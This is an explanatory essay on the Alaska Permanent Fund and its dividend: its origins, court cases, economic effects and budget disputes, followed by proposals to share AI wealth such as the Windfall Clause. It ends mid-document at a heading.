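# The Alaska Permanent Fund as a model for sharing AI wealth

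## How Alaska turned oil revenue into a yearly payment, 1969–1982

The Alaska Permanent Fund is a state-owned investment fund that Alaska has built from oil and mineral revenue since 1976. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly Permanent Fund Dividend, with every eligible resident, including children, receiving the same amount in a given year. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to concentrate wealth in the few companies that own the technology often point to Alaska, because the public there already owns part of a major source of wealth and everyone gets a share. The arrangement has also lasted. The fund held $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*, a history by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state corporation that manages the fund.

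A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a government, often set up to save income from oil. A social wealth fund is a sovereign wealth fund whose stated purpose is to give the whole population a share of the returns. A citizen's dividend is an equal payment to every member of a community, justified as that person's share of wealth owned in common. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or work requirement, and is usually meant to cover basic needs. Alaska's payment is closer to a citizen's dividend. Widerquist and Howard (2012), in *Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend*, count it as only a partial and irregular basic income, since the amount changes from year to year and is too small to live on.

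Economists use the term "resource rent" for the income from a natural resource beyond the cost of extracting it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and producing it costs $40 in total, including an ordinary return for the investors. The other $30 is rent. The company would still pump the oil if it kept only a little of that $30, so a government can in principle take most of it without stopping production.

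The claim that such income belongs to everyone is much older than the oil industry. Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state was common property. He thought farmers deserved the value they added by working the land, but that owners owed the community a ground rent because private ownership shut everyone else out. Paine wanted to collect this rent through a 10% charge on inheritances. A national fund would then pay each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich and poor would both receive the money, as compensation for a lost right. Widerquist and Howard give a modern version of the argument. They treat a resource tax as a user fee, since whoever takes a resource makes it unavailable to others and should pay them for it.

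It is harder to say who "the others" are. If the earth belongs to everyone, people outside Alaska seem to have a claim on its oil too. Alaska never had to settle that question, because the state held legal title to the land.

### The $900 million lease sale

Alaska became a state in 1959 and was soon short of money. Federal law let it select land from federal holdings, and state geologists picked ground on the Arctic coast, known as the North Slope. In February 1968 the Atlantic Richfield Company announced that it had struck oil there, at Prudhoe Bay. The field proved to be the largest ever found in North America.

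On 10 September 1969 the state auctioned drilling leases around the discovery. The Alaska Division of Oil and Gas's *Summary of All Lease Sale Results* lists $900,041,605 in winning bids for 164 tracts, an average of $2,182 an acre. A January 1967 sale that also included North Slope land had brought in about $34 an acre. The 1969 sale raised roughly five to seven times the state's annual budget, depending on whose budget figure one uses.

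The state spent all the money within a few years, before any oil entered the pipeline in 1977. It went to schools, student loans, grants to local governments, and monthly payments to long-resident Alaskans over 65. Polls showed that a large majority of Alaskans thought the money had been wasted. That is debatable. Cliff Groh, a lawyer who worked on the dividend law as a young legislative aide, disagreed. He told the public radio station KTOO, for *Alaska, Inc*, that a poor new state had needed the services, especially education. But the belief that Alaska had wasted its first windfall did more than any economic argument to make people want to protect part of the next one from being spent.

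### The 1976 amendment

In January 1970, Governor Keith Miller proposed putting $500 million of the lease money into a permanent fund, but the legislature did not pass the bill. In 1975 legislators passed an ordinary bill to create a fund, and Governor Jay Hammond vetoed it. Groh and the economist Gregg Erickson, writing in Widerquist and Howard's book, trace the veto to legal advice. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to earmark revenue, and Hammond's attorney general had concluded that the ban covered oil royalties. Hammond later gave a more political reason, that the most influential interests would be able to control a fund created only by statute. A constitutional amendment would address both concerns. Only two of the 60 legislators opposed putting one on the ballot, and in November 1976 voters approved it by 75,588 to 38,518.

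The amendment's first sentence requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease rentals, lease bonuses and a few related receipts in a permanent fund, and allows the principal to be used only for income-producing investments. The second sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The constitution therefore protects the principal but lets the legislature decide how to use the income, and it does not mention a dividend.

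That silence was deliberate. Supporters of the amendment had talked of dams, day-care centres, a reserve for bad years and cash payments, but agreed only on setting some money aside. Two House committee chairmen who favoured a dividend noted in an official report that the amendment's second sentence would permit one, but otherwise the idea's backers kept quiet. Their caution was justified, as cash distribution and revenue-sharing ranked 19th out of 22 possible uses of the fund in a poll commissioned by a Senate committee in 1977.

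The first deposit, on 28 February 1977, was only $734,000. *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, a paper from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's trustees for the 2026 anniversary, gives the amount as $734 million, which is almost certainly a slip. The corporation's other histories all give the smaller figure, as did the trustees' chair in the corporation's *Alaska Permanent Fund 40th Anniversary Recognized at APFC's Board of Trustees Meeting* (2017). The larger figure is also implausible because Groh and Erickson put the state's entire oil revenue for fiscal 1978, after the pipeline had opened, at $442 million.

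### Principal and earnings reserve

The amendment's 25% rule applies to the royalties and other payments Alaska receives under leases as a landowner, but not to the taxes it collects from oil companies. A royalty is a share of production that the lease fixes in advance (12.5% in the leases of 1969), while the state can change its taxes later. From the fund's creation to mid-2010, Alaska received $103.5 billion in oil revenue, by Groh and Erickson's count in Widerquist and Howard, and deposited $11.9 billion of it, a little over 11%, in the fund under the rule. Legislators chose to add another $7.0 billion. They also transferred $12.7 billion of the fund's earnings into the principal to make up for inflation, more than the rule had brought in.

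Alaska took four years to decide what to do with the principal. Leading state senators wanted a development bank that would lend to Alaskan businesses, because they believed outside bankers were prejudiced against those businesses. House members wanted a savings account run by cautious investors, and feared that a bank would hand the money to the well connected. The House won in 1980, partly because oil prices had jumped after the Iranian revolution, leaving enough money for loan programmes outside the fund. A law passed that year created the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, with its own board of trustees, to manage the investments, which were all bonds at first. The fund bought its first shares and real estate in 1983 and later expanded into foreign markets and private companies, according to the corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*.

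The money sits in two accounts, which the corporation invests together:

- The principal holds the royalty deposits, the legislature's extra deposits and the transfers for inflation. The legislature cannot spend it.
- The earnings reserve receives the fund's realised income: interest, rents, company dividends, and profits on assets that the managers have actually sold. The legislature can spend this account by majority vote.

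If a share in the portfolio doubles in price and the managers keep it, the gain is "unrealised" and none of it reaches the earnings reserve. Spendable income therefore depends partly on when the managers sell.

### Hammond's case for a dividend

Hammond, a Republican who had been a trapper, a bush pilot and a commercial fisherman, had been trying since the 1960s to give residents shares in the income from local resources. As manager of Bristol Bay Borough, a salmon district, he saw a study showing that 97% of the money from its fishing went to people who lived elsewhere. He proposed a 3% tax on the catch. The proceeds would go into an investment account, and each resident would receive a new dividend-paying share every year. Voters rejected the tax twice and accepted it only after he replaced the shares with a cut in property taxes.

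As governor he tried something similar, using a higher tax on natural gas to fund a $150 income-tax credit for Alaskans. Almost nobody remembered the credit afterwards, so he decided that any future dividend had to be a cheque.

In *Diapering the Devil*, a memoir published after his death, Hammond (2012) gave seven reasons for a dividend. The first was to protect the fund. He thought politicians would raid an account that nobody felt was theirs, so he wanted "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any use of the money that threatened their payments. Another was fairness, which he described as setting "collective greed against selective greed". He argued that Alaska was already sharing out its oil wealth through programmes such as cheap loans that were not based on need, whereas an equal cheque would reach everyone. In one year the state lost more on those loans, which went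 to 6% of the people, than it paid in dividends.

Contributors to a single book disagree about whether Hammond also meant the dividend as a basic income. Widerquist and Howard say that the guaranteed-income movement of the 1960s and 1970s influenced him, and that he saw the fund as a chance to create something like it. Groh and Erickson deny that Hammond and his allies were trying to build an income floor, and say the idea of common ownership united them. Groh was there, which gives his account some weight, and he repeated the point in *What were the original arguments for the Permanent Fund dividend?* (Groh 2019), writing that Hammond "never thought much" of the dividend as a safety net. But Hammond's own list includes getting people off welfare. The safest reading is probably that he welcomed the help to poor Alaskans, especially rural ones, but thought they should have the money because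 they owned it.

Hammond's idea of equal ownership at first allowed for unequal payments. Under his plan, "Alaska, Inc.", residents would collect one share for every year they lived in the state. He reasoned that long-time residents had owned the oil and put up with Alaska's high prices for longer. Shares that built up slowly would also give outsiders little reason to move north for the money. The legislature passed a version of this plan in 1980, after Hammond threatened to veto the pet projects of members who kept the bill from a vote. Each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would get $50 and someone who had lived there throughout would get $1,050.

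### Zobel v. Williams and the equal payment

Ron and Penny Zobel, two lawyers who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. They won in the trial court but lost 3–2 in the Alaska Supreme Court. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in *Zobel v. Williams* on 14 June 1982.

The Zobels relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which limits a state's power to treat its people differently. The Court applied its most lenient test, which requires only that the distinction rationally serve a legitimate purpose. One of the three purposes Alaska offered was to encourage people to settle and stay. The Court answered that a payment for residence during the 21 years before the law existed could not influence anyone's decision to stay.

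The state's second argument was that equal shares would give residents a motive to press for risky investments and fast drilling now, because each person's share would shrink as the population grew. Shares that grew with length of residence, the state argued, would make people more patient. The Court did not dispute this reasoning, but again saw no connection between it and rewarding people for past years of residence.

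The Court held that the third purpose, rewarding residents for their past contributions to Alaska, was itself illegitimate. It reasoned that a state that could scale dividends by length of residence could do the same with university tuition, government jobs or taxes, and would end up with permanent classes of citizens. The justices did not decide whether a scheme that counted only future years of residence would have been lawful.

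Hammond had prepared a "backstop" bill in case the Court struck down his first law. It would pay the same amount to everyone who had lived in Alaska for at least six months. This bill was much harder to pass because equal payments gave no group a special reason to fight for them, and in January 1982 at most ten of the 60 legislators were in favour. One conservative opponent tore up a play-money $1,000 bill on the House floor to show what she thought the state would be doing with its assets. A liberal member worried that villagers' cheques would go straight to the merchants they owed money. Hammond again threatened vetoes and a special session, and the bill passed 27–12 in the House and 16–3 in the Senate, 11 days before the Court ruled. Outsiders now admire the equal share more than any other feature of the Alaskan model, but Hammond, its chief sponsor, was so disappointed at losing his original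 plan that he signed the bill in private.

The first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out that summer. The fund was still too small to support payments that large, and the legislature covered them with surplus oil revenue.

### How the state calculated the dividend

Later dividends came from the earnings reserve, under a formula that was still in the Alaska Legislature's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018). The calculation goes as follows:

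1. Add up the fund's realised net income for the last five fiscal years.
2. Take 21% of the total.
3. Give half of that to the dividend.
4. Subtract running costs and a few other charges.
5. Divide the rest by the number of eligible applicants.

Step 1 gives a five-year total, so 20% of it would be one average year's income. The 21% is therefore slightly more than an average year's income, and the dividend's half is slightly more than half of an average year's income. Averaging also means that one bad year in the markets lowers the payment without eliminating it.

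Malone reported in *Alaska permanent fund divided this year's $900 payment breaks decline* that about 640,000 people were due $900 each for the 2013 dividend, a total of $576 million. Leaving aside the deductions in step 4, that total implies a five-year income of about $5.49 billion, since 21% of $5.49 billion is $1.153 billion and half of that is $576 million. The true income must have been a little higher to cover the deductions.

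The formula only determines how much the state sets aside for the dividend, and the legislature still has to approve the money every year. But many Alaskans came to regard the dividend as an entitlement, and some believed that the constitution guaranteed it.

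## What the dividend did for Alaskans, and how it lost ground to the state budget, 1982–2026

The dividend interests economists because very few governments have paid cash to a whole population for decades, with no conditions about work or need. The amount has varied a lot. It was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015.

### Work

Critics of unconditional cash usually worry that people will work less. Studies of lottery winners and of American income experiments in the 1970s suggest that 10% more unearned income lowers earnings by about 1%. But those payments went to small groups or lasted only a few years. When everyone in a state gets money, people spend some of it locally, and shops and restaurants may hire more staff. To measure the combined effect, researchers have to estimate how many Alaskans would have had jobs without the dividend.

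Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, made that estimate with a method called synthetic control. No single state is much like Alaska, so they built a comparison from several:

1. They took Alaska's figures for 1977–1981, before the dividend: the share of people with jobs, and the mix of ages, sexes, education and industries.
2. They gave other states weights, adding up to one, so that the weighted average came as close as possible to those figures. For employment, the weights fell on Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.
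3. They followed this "synthetic Alaska" from 1982 to 2014. The gap between it and the real Alaska is the estimated effect of the dividend.
4. They repeated the exercise 1,836 times for other states and other starting years, to see how big a gap can appear by chance.

Before the dividend, 63.9% of Alaskans aged 16 and over had jobs. Afterwards, the gap in employment rates between Alaska and its synthetic twin averaged 0.1 percentage points, and 94% of the chance comparisons produced a larger gap. However, the share of Alaskans in part-time jobs rose by 1.8 points, from a base of about 10%, and most of the increase seems to have been among married women.

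Jones and Marinescu think that local spending created enough jobs to make up for people working less. From the lottery studies, they calculate that the dividend should have lowered employment by 1.7 points, while the extra spending should have raised it by 1.0. Their evidence for this offset is weaker than their headline result. The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it includes the 1.7-point fall they would expect with no offsetting jobs. A collapse in employment is therefore very unlikely, but the dividend could have reduced employment slightly or increased it. The part-time result also depends somewhat on the choice of weights. When Jones and Marinescu used one set of weights for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment went up by 3.2.

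Alaska was also changing in other ways around the time the dividend began. Workers had finished the oil pipeline in 1977, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023) argue in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* that these events make it hard to attribute any long-run trend to the dividend. Jones and Marinescu tested the tax repeal separately and found no effect on employment, but they had only about two years of data between the repeal and the first dividend.

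Bibler and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at short periods. The state pays the dividend each autumn, and the amount changes from year to year, so they used monthly survey data from 1994 to 2017 to compare how much Alaskans worked in the months after large and small payments. For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.25 fewer hours a week in those months, and mothers of young children cut their hours most. Men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job, which is the best direct evidence that spending the dividend creates work. Overall, they estimate that an extra $1,000 reduces total work by 0.8% over a year.

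An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) found a larger effect on men, with both men and women working less when their families received more dividend money. Bibler and colleagues object that this result comes from comparing large families with small ones, which differ in many other ways. That seems a serious flaw. The better studies point to slightly less work by some women and no large loss of jobs.

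### Spending and crime

The idea that dividends create jobs depends on people spending them soon after they arrive. Standard economic theory predicts that they won't, because Alaskans know the money is coming and can plan for it by spreading their spending over the year. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) found in household survey data that spending barely changed when the dividend came, even though the same families spent more when they got tax refunds.

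Lorenz Kueng (2018) came to the opposite conclusion using transaction records from a personal finance website. People quickly spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services, and well-off households reacted the most. Kueng argued that these households don't bother to plan because they lose little by spending a predictable cheque when it arrives. His result is probably closer to the truth because transaction records are more reliable than people's memories of what they bought, although users of a finance website are not typical Alaskans. Jones and Marinescu doubled the figure to 50 cents to allow for cars, appliances and other durable goods, so their estimate of new jobs rests partly on a guess.

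Paying everyone at once could also cause trouble. Using Anchorage police reports, Guettabi, Reimer and Brett Watson (2020) found that incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 14% on the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, violent crime did not change, and the effects over a full year were small. Households also spend some of the money on basic needs. Alaska has the lowest rate of running water at home of any state, and Johnson, Molina and colleagues (2024) found that the dividend led households in 18 villages to pay more towards their water services.

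### Poverty

The dividend's effect on poverty is larger and easier to see, but official statistics miss much of it. Census questionnaires don't mention the dividend, and most people answer them before the October payment, when last year's money is easy to forget. The surveys also leave out the income of children under 15, including their dividends. More than 90% of Alaskans typically get a dividend, yet 30% of households reported no income in the categories that should include it.

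In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, Berman and Reamey (2016) added the dividends missing from census records to each family's income, then counted how many families fell below the federal poverty line with and without the dividend. According to Saport's (2017) summary, *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*, they found that the dividend lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, cutting the number of poor Alaskans by about a third. They also found that the poverty rate had been 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower each year since 1990 than it would have been without the dividend. The 2015 payment was unusually large, so that year shows the dividend at its most effective. The method also assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which probably exaggerates the effect only slightly, since studies of the dividend's effect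 on work found only small changes.

The payment matters most where there are few jobs. About 60,000 Alaska Natives live in villages with no road to a larger town. *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (Berman, 2018) found that the dividend reduced the number of poor people in these communities by 22% in 2011–2015, compared with 46% in 2000. Older people gained more than others, and many of them also receive payments from corporations that Congress set up in 1971 to settle Native land claims. The poverty line fits these villages poorly because it doesn't account for their very high prices or for the fish and game that families catch for themselves.

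*A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024), a later study of the whole state, estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20% to 40% since 1990. About 10% of children live in poor families, and up to 15% would without the dividend. The dividend has a much smaller effect on inequality because rich people get the same cheque. It lowers the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1, by only 0.02. Its effect on poverty has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the value of the payments.

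### Too small to live on

None of this is good evidence about an income people could live on. The 2026 payment of $1,200 comes to about $23 a week, and the record 2022 payment of $3,284, which included a one-off energy supplement, comes to about $63. It isn't surprising that hardly anyone left a job, since hardly anyone could afford to on payments this small.

Jones and Marinescu give a partial answer by estimating that the average household's dividends, about $3,900 a year, are worth roughly $119,000 today when added up over a lifetime. That is more than most of the prizes in the main lottery study, which found little sign that larger sums have disproportionately large effects. But few families could borrow $119,000 against their future dividends, and money that arrives a little at a time gives them less freedom than a lottery prize. A payment ten times as large might also influence decisions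 that the dividend barely affects, such as when to retire or whether both parents should work. The government would also have to fund it, probably through new taxes, which Alaska didn't need for its dividend and which would themselves change how much people work.

### The 2016 veto

For more than 30 years, the legislature paid whatever the dividend formula produced. Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska had no income tax or statewide sales tax to make up for the lost revenue, so it faced an enormous deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of just over $2,000.

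The following January, a group of state senators tried to restore the rest. Their bill, the Alaska Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 1(STA)* (2017), would have taken $683 million from the earnings reserve, the part of the fund that legislators can spend. It did not become law. One sponsor, Mike Dunleavy, was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the state never went back to paying the formula amount.

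Another sponsor, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued. They argued that the law already required the corporation to transfer the formula amount every year, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017. The constitution bans earmarking, which is why Hammond had turned to a constitutional amendment in the 1970s. The Court held that the 1976 amendment exempted the oil money going into the fund from this ban, but not the income coming out. The dividend therefore needs an appropriation each year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

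### The 2018 draw law

Until 2018, the state mostly used the fund's income to pay dividends and protect the principal against inflation. That year the legislature began using it to fund the government as well, under a new law that allowed a yearly transfer to the state called the percent-of-market-value draw. According to *The Role of Sovereign Wealth Funds in Saving, Stabilization, and Generating Income* (Rietveld, 2020), a paper for the fund's trustees, the draw was limited to 5.25% of the fund's average value at first, and to 5% from fiscal year 2022. The average covers the first five of the last six fiscal years. Because the draw is based on the fund's total value, it does not depend on which assets the managers sold that year.

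But the legislature did not decide how to divide the draw between dividends and public services, and it left the old dividend formula in law without following it. Each spring, legislators have to divide a single sum between payments to residents and spending on schools, health care, police and other services. The dividend, which the fund's investment returns used to determine, now depends on the state of the budget.

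*Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) estimates that the formula would have given about $2,910 per person in 2019. The state paid $1,606, a difference of $5,216 for a family of four. High oil prices allowed the state to pay a record dividend in 2022, but by 2025 the dividend had fallen to $1,000.

In 2026 the dividend was $1,000 again, plus $200 in energy relief, for nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much.

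The fund has never been larger. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) puts it at $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, after a 12.42% return for the year. The draw for the fiscal year that began the next day is $4.0 billion. Paying 600,000 people $1,000 each takes $0.6 billion, or 15% of that draw. The energy relief raises the total for residents to $0.72 billion, or 18%, and leaves the rest for the government. If legislators split the draw evenly between dividends and the budget, each person would get about $3,300, but the state would have to find another $1.4 billion a year for its budget.

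### Inflation and the earnings reserve

Legislators also approved no transfers to protect the principal from inflation for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation estimates that the 2026 transfer would have been $1.5 billion. The money remains in the fund's earnings reserve, where legislators can spend it. In July 2026 the corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026) listed $1.7 billion set aside for inflation-proofing, so the transfers may resume soon.

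By law, the state calculates the draw from the value of the entire fund but can take the money only from the reserve. Rietveld warns that a few years of low realised profits could empty the reserve even if the fund as a whole were healthy. Alaska would then have no legal way to pay for either the dividend or the services that depend on the draw. In June 2026 the reserve held $10.6 billion in realised earnings beyond the coming year's draw, enough for about two and a half more draws of that size with no new income.

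Over the long run, the fund has to earn 5% plus inflation to keep its value. It fell short in the five years to mid-2023, as the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* reported. The trustees want to merge the two accounts into one constitutionally protected fund with automatic inflation-proofing. That would fix the reserve problem, but, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* (2025), legislators would still decide how much goes to dividends.

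### Who should bear the cost

The case against cutting the dividend is mainly that cuts take a larger share of income from poorer families. A cut of $1,000 per resident costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of income for a family earning $40,000 but only 2% for one earning $200,000. Even a flat-rate income tax that raised the same amount would take a smaller share from the poorer family. Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, adds that it gives ordinary families investment income, which rich families already have. Without the dividend, the bottom 90% of Alaskan households received 3.2% of their income from investments and property from 2010 to 2024, against 9.5% for the top tenth. With the dividends that the state actually paid, the figures were 7.1% and 10.5%.

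People who would rather fund services point to the state's dependence on the draw, which supplies more than half of Alaska's general fund revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's 2025 annual report. Oil income is unpredictable and likely to decline, so a much larger dividend would mean deep cuts or new taxes. Poor families need schools and clinics too, and the dividend sends just as much money to people who don't need it. Jones and Marinescu found signs that education spending fell after the dividend began, although the comparison states were a poor match for Alaska on this measure.

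Supporters of this view also cite the fund's history. Saport describes paying for public services as the fund's original purpose. That claim is too strong, because the amendment's backers had agreed on little beyond saving the money. But the constitution does send the fund's income to the general budget by default.

Both sides have a point, but they often overlook a third option. Alaska could pay a larger dividend and still fund its services if it brought back an income tax. Its old tax, abolished in 1980, had rates from 3% to 14.5%. Richer residents would then pay more of the cost, as would people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere and receive no dividend. If the aim is to protect poor households, this is the better option, although it would mean taxing people's wages to send them cheques, which many Alaskans find absurd.

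In June 2026, Walker, who was running for governor again, and his running mate, Randy Hoffbeck, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each resident. They said this would close much of the state's deficit, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. Paying 600,000 people would cost $6 billion, as much as ten years of dividends at the 2026 rate, and children born afterwards would get nothing.

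## The first plans to share technology and AI wealth, 2018–2022

While Alaska's legislators argued over how large a dividend the state could afford, people elsewhere had begun to see the fund as a model for the whole country. In 2018 Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, published a plan for a national social wealth fund. The federal government would gradually build up a portfolio of company shares and other assets, partly through new levies on companies. Every adult citizen would own one share of the fund, which they could not sell, and would receive the same yearly dividend. Bruenig cited Alaska as evidence that this could work. His plan kept Alaska's fund and equal payments but drew on the wealth of businesses in general instead of oil royalties.

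Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, brought the comparison to a much larger audience. He promised every adult citizen $1,000 a month and told voters that technology could do for the country what oil had done for Alaska. But he planned to raise much of the money with a 10% value-added tax, which businesses pay at each stage of production and mostly pass on to their customers. The tax would have applied to most of what people buy, not only to technology. His plan also had no fund, so Congress could have cut the payment in any budget, much as Alaska's governor cut the dividend in 2016.

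The tax is easier to defend than the comparison with oil. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, has found that a value-added tax combined with a basic income can be more progressive than the income tax. He described this finding in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar held by GovAI, an AI policy research group.

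### The Windfall Clause

Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had a narrower worry, that one company might earn more from AI than any company has ever earned. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits become extremely large. O'Keefe explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that the name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI helped fund the work and employed O'Keefe by the time the report appeared.

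Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, while the promise was still cheap. The thresholds are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed sum in dollars might look ordinary after decades of fast growth, but 1% of the world economy would still be extraordinary. O'Keefe and colleagues offered a schedule as an illustration. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its band:

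| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, earned enough that it would have owed anything, and "The Windfall Clause" found no company in history that had reached the 20% band. The small payments in the 1% band are for practice. They would give everyone time to set up the system and make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

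One example in the report imagines a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasts put gross world product at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

1. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
2. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24 billion.
3. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profit and more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. But if the world has about 10 billion people in 2060, an equal split would give each person about $49 a year, far less than Alaska's dividend.

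### Why company law might allow it

Directors have to act in their company's interests, so it is unclear whether they may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts give directors a lot of freedom and accept that donations can benefit a company by creating goodwill. However, the gifts must be "reasonable", and judges use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

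The authors answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size, but in 2005 nobody knew what the options would be worth.

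"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost by assuming that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at 10% a year gives $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper's formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 instead, the usual way to apply a 10% rate, gives about $1.1 billion, which a very large company could still afford.

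The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a windfall. With a 20% chance, the same method would give a cost of $13 billion, which directors would find hard to present as an ordinary donation. The legal argument is therefore strongest for companies that will probably never owe anything. The business case also weakens as a company's prospects improve. *The Windfall Clause* predicted that signatories would find it easier to recruit researchers and would face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation, but it called the project time-sensitive because a company that expects a windfall has much less reason to sign.

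### Enforcement, racing and distribution

A company that regretted its promise would try to avoid keeping it. It might move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would write the contract to cover the whole corporate group. It might pay its shareholders first, but Delaware law makes a company count its debts before paying dividends. Or it might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the owners would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

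These measures are good protection against accounting tricks but weaker against a company that refuses to pay, since a company with that much money would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. The paper suggests giving the distributors, the bodies that would receive and spend the money, a stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court, but it acknowledges that no contract is entirely safe.

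John Bridge, who studied the clause under several legal systems, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a company breaks its promise. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, he argued that a court's usual way of calculating damages would probably not compensate for the breach. One reason may be that damages normally cover the losses of whoever signed the contract. A distributor that only passes money on to other people loses little itself when the money doesn't arrive.

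Investors might also prefer a company that has promised nothing, which would help the less public-spirited side in a race to build advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributors in shares and letting the company sell new investors a class of shares with an earlier claim on the windfall. Existing shareholders would then bear the cost, and the company could still raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives.

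Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that the clause might make chief executives race harder. Most chief executives own only a small part of their company, so other shareholders would get most of the profit from winning. A chief executive would have more reason to win if the clause sent that money to causes they cared about. This objection has some force against the original design, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to sign by letting them influence how the money is spent.

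The authors left open who would distribute the money, and sketched three possibilities:

- A panel of experts from several countries would fund whatever projects improved people's lives most per dollar.
- A "Windfall Trust" would hold the money for every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary.
- A group of specialist teams would use AI to work on shared goals such as ending poverty.

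The trust is the option most like Alaska's fund, but the authors did not want to spend everything on equal payments. They cited estimates by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that malaria prevention and some other health programmes do more good per dollar than cash. Their preference makes sense if the aim is to help people as much as possible, but it fits poorly with the idea behind a citizen's dividend, that the money already belongs to the people who receive it.

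### What became of the idea

The Future of Humanity Institute said it would continue the discussion with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause since then, and the institute closed in 2024.

OpenAI had already made a similar promise. It began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. The cap was based on each investor's return rather than on the company's profit relative to the world economy, which the Windfall Clause uses.

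OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised and gave its investors ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI does moderately well, the non-profit is probably better off this way, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their limit. If OpenAI earns an enormous windfall, the case the cap was meant for, private shareholders will keep most of it. OpenAI dropped the cap just as very large returns had begun to look plausible. A promise to share profits costs a company little when it is made early, and it is only useful if the company can't renegotiate it once those profits are large.

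### The American Equity Fund

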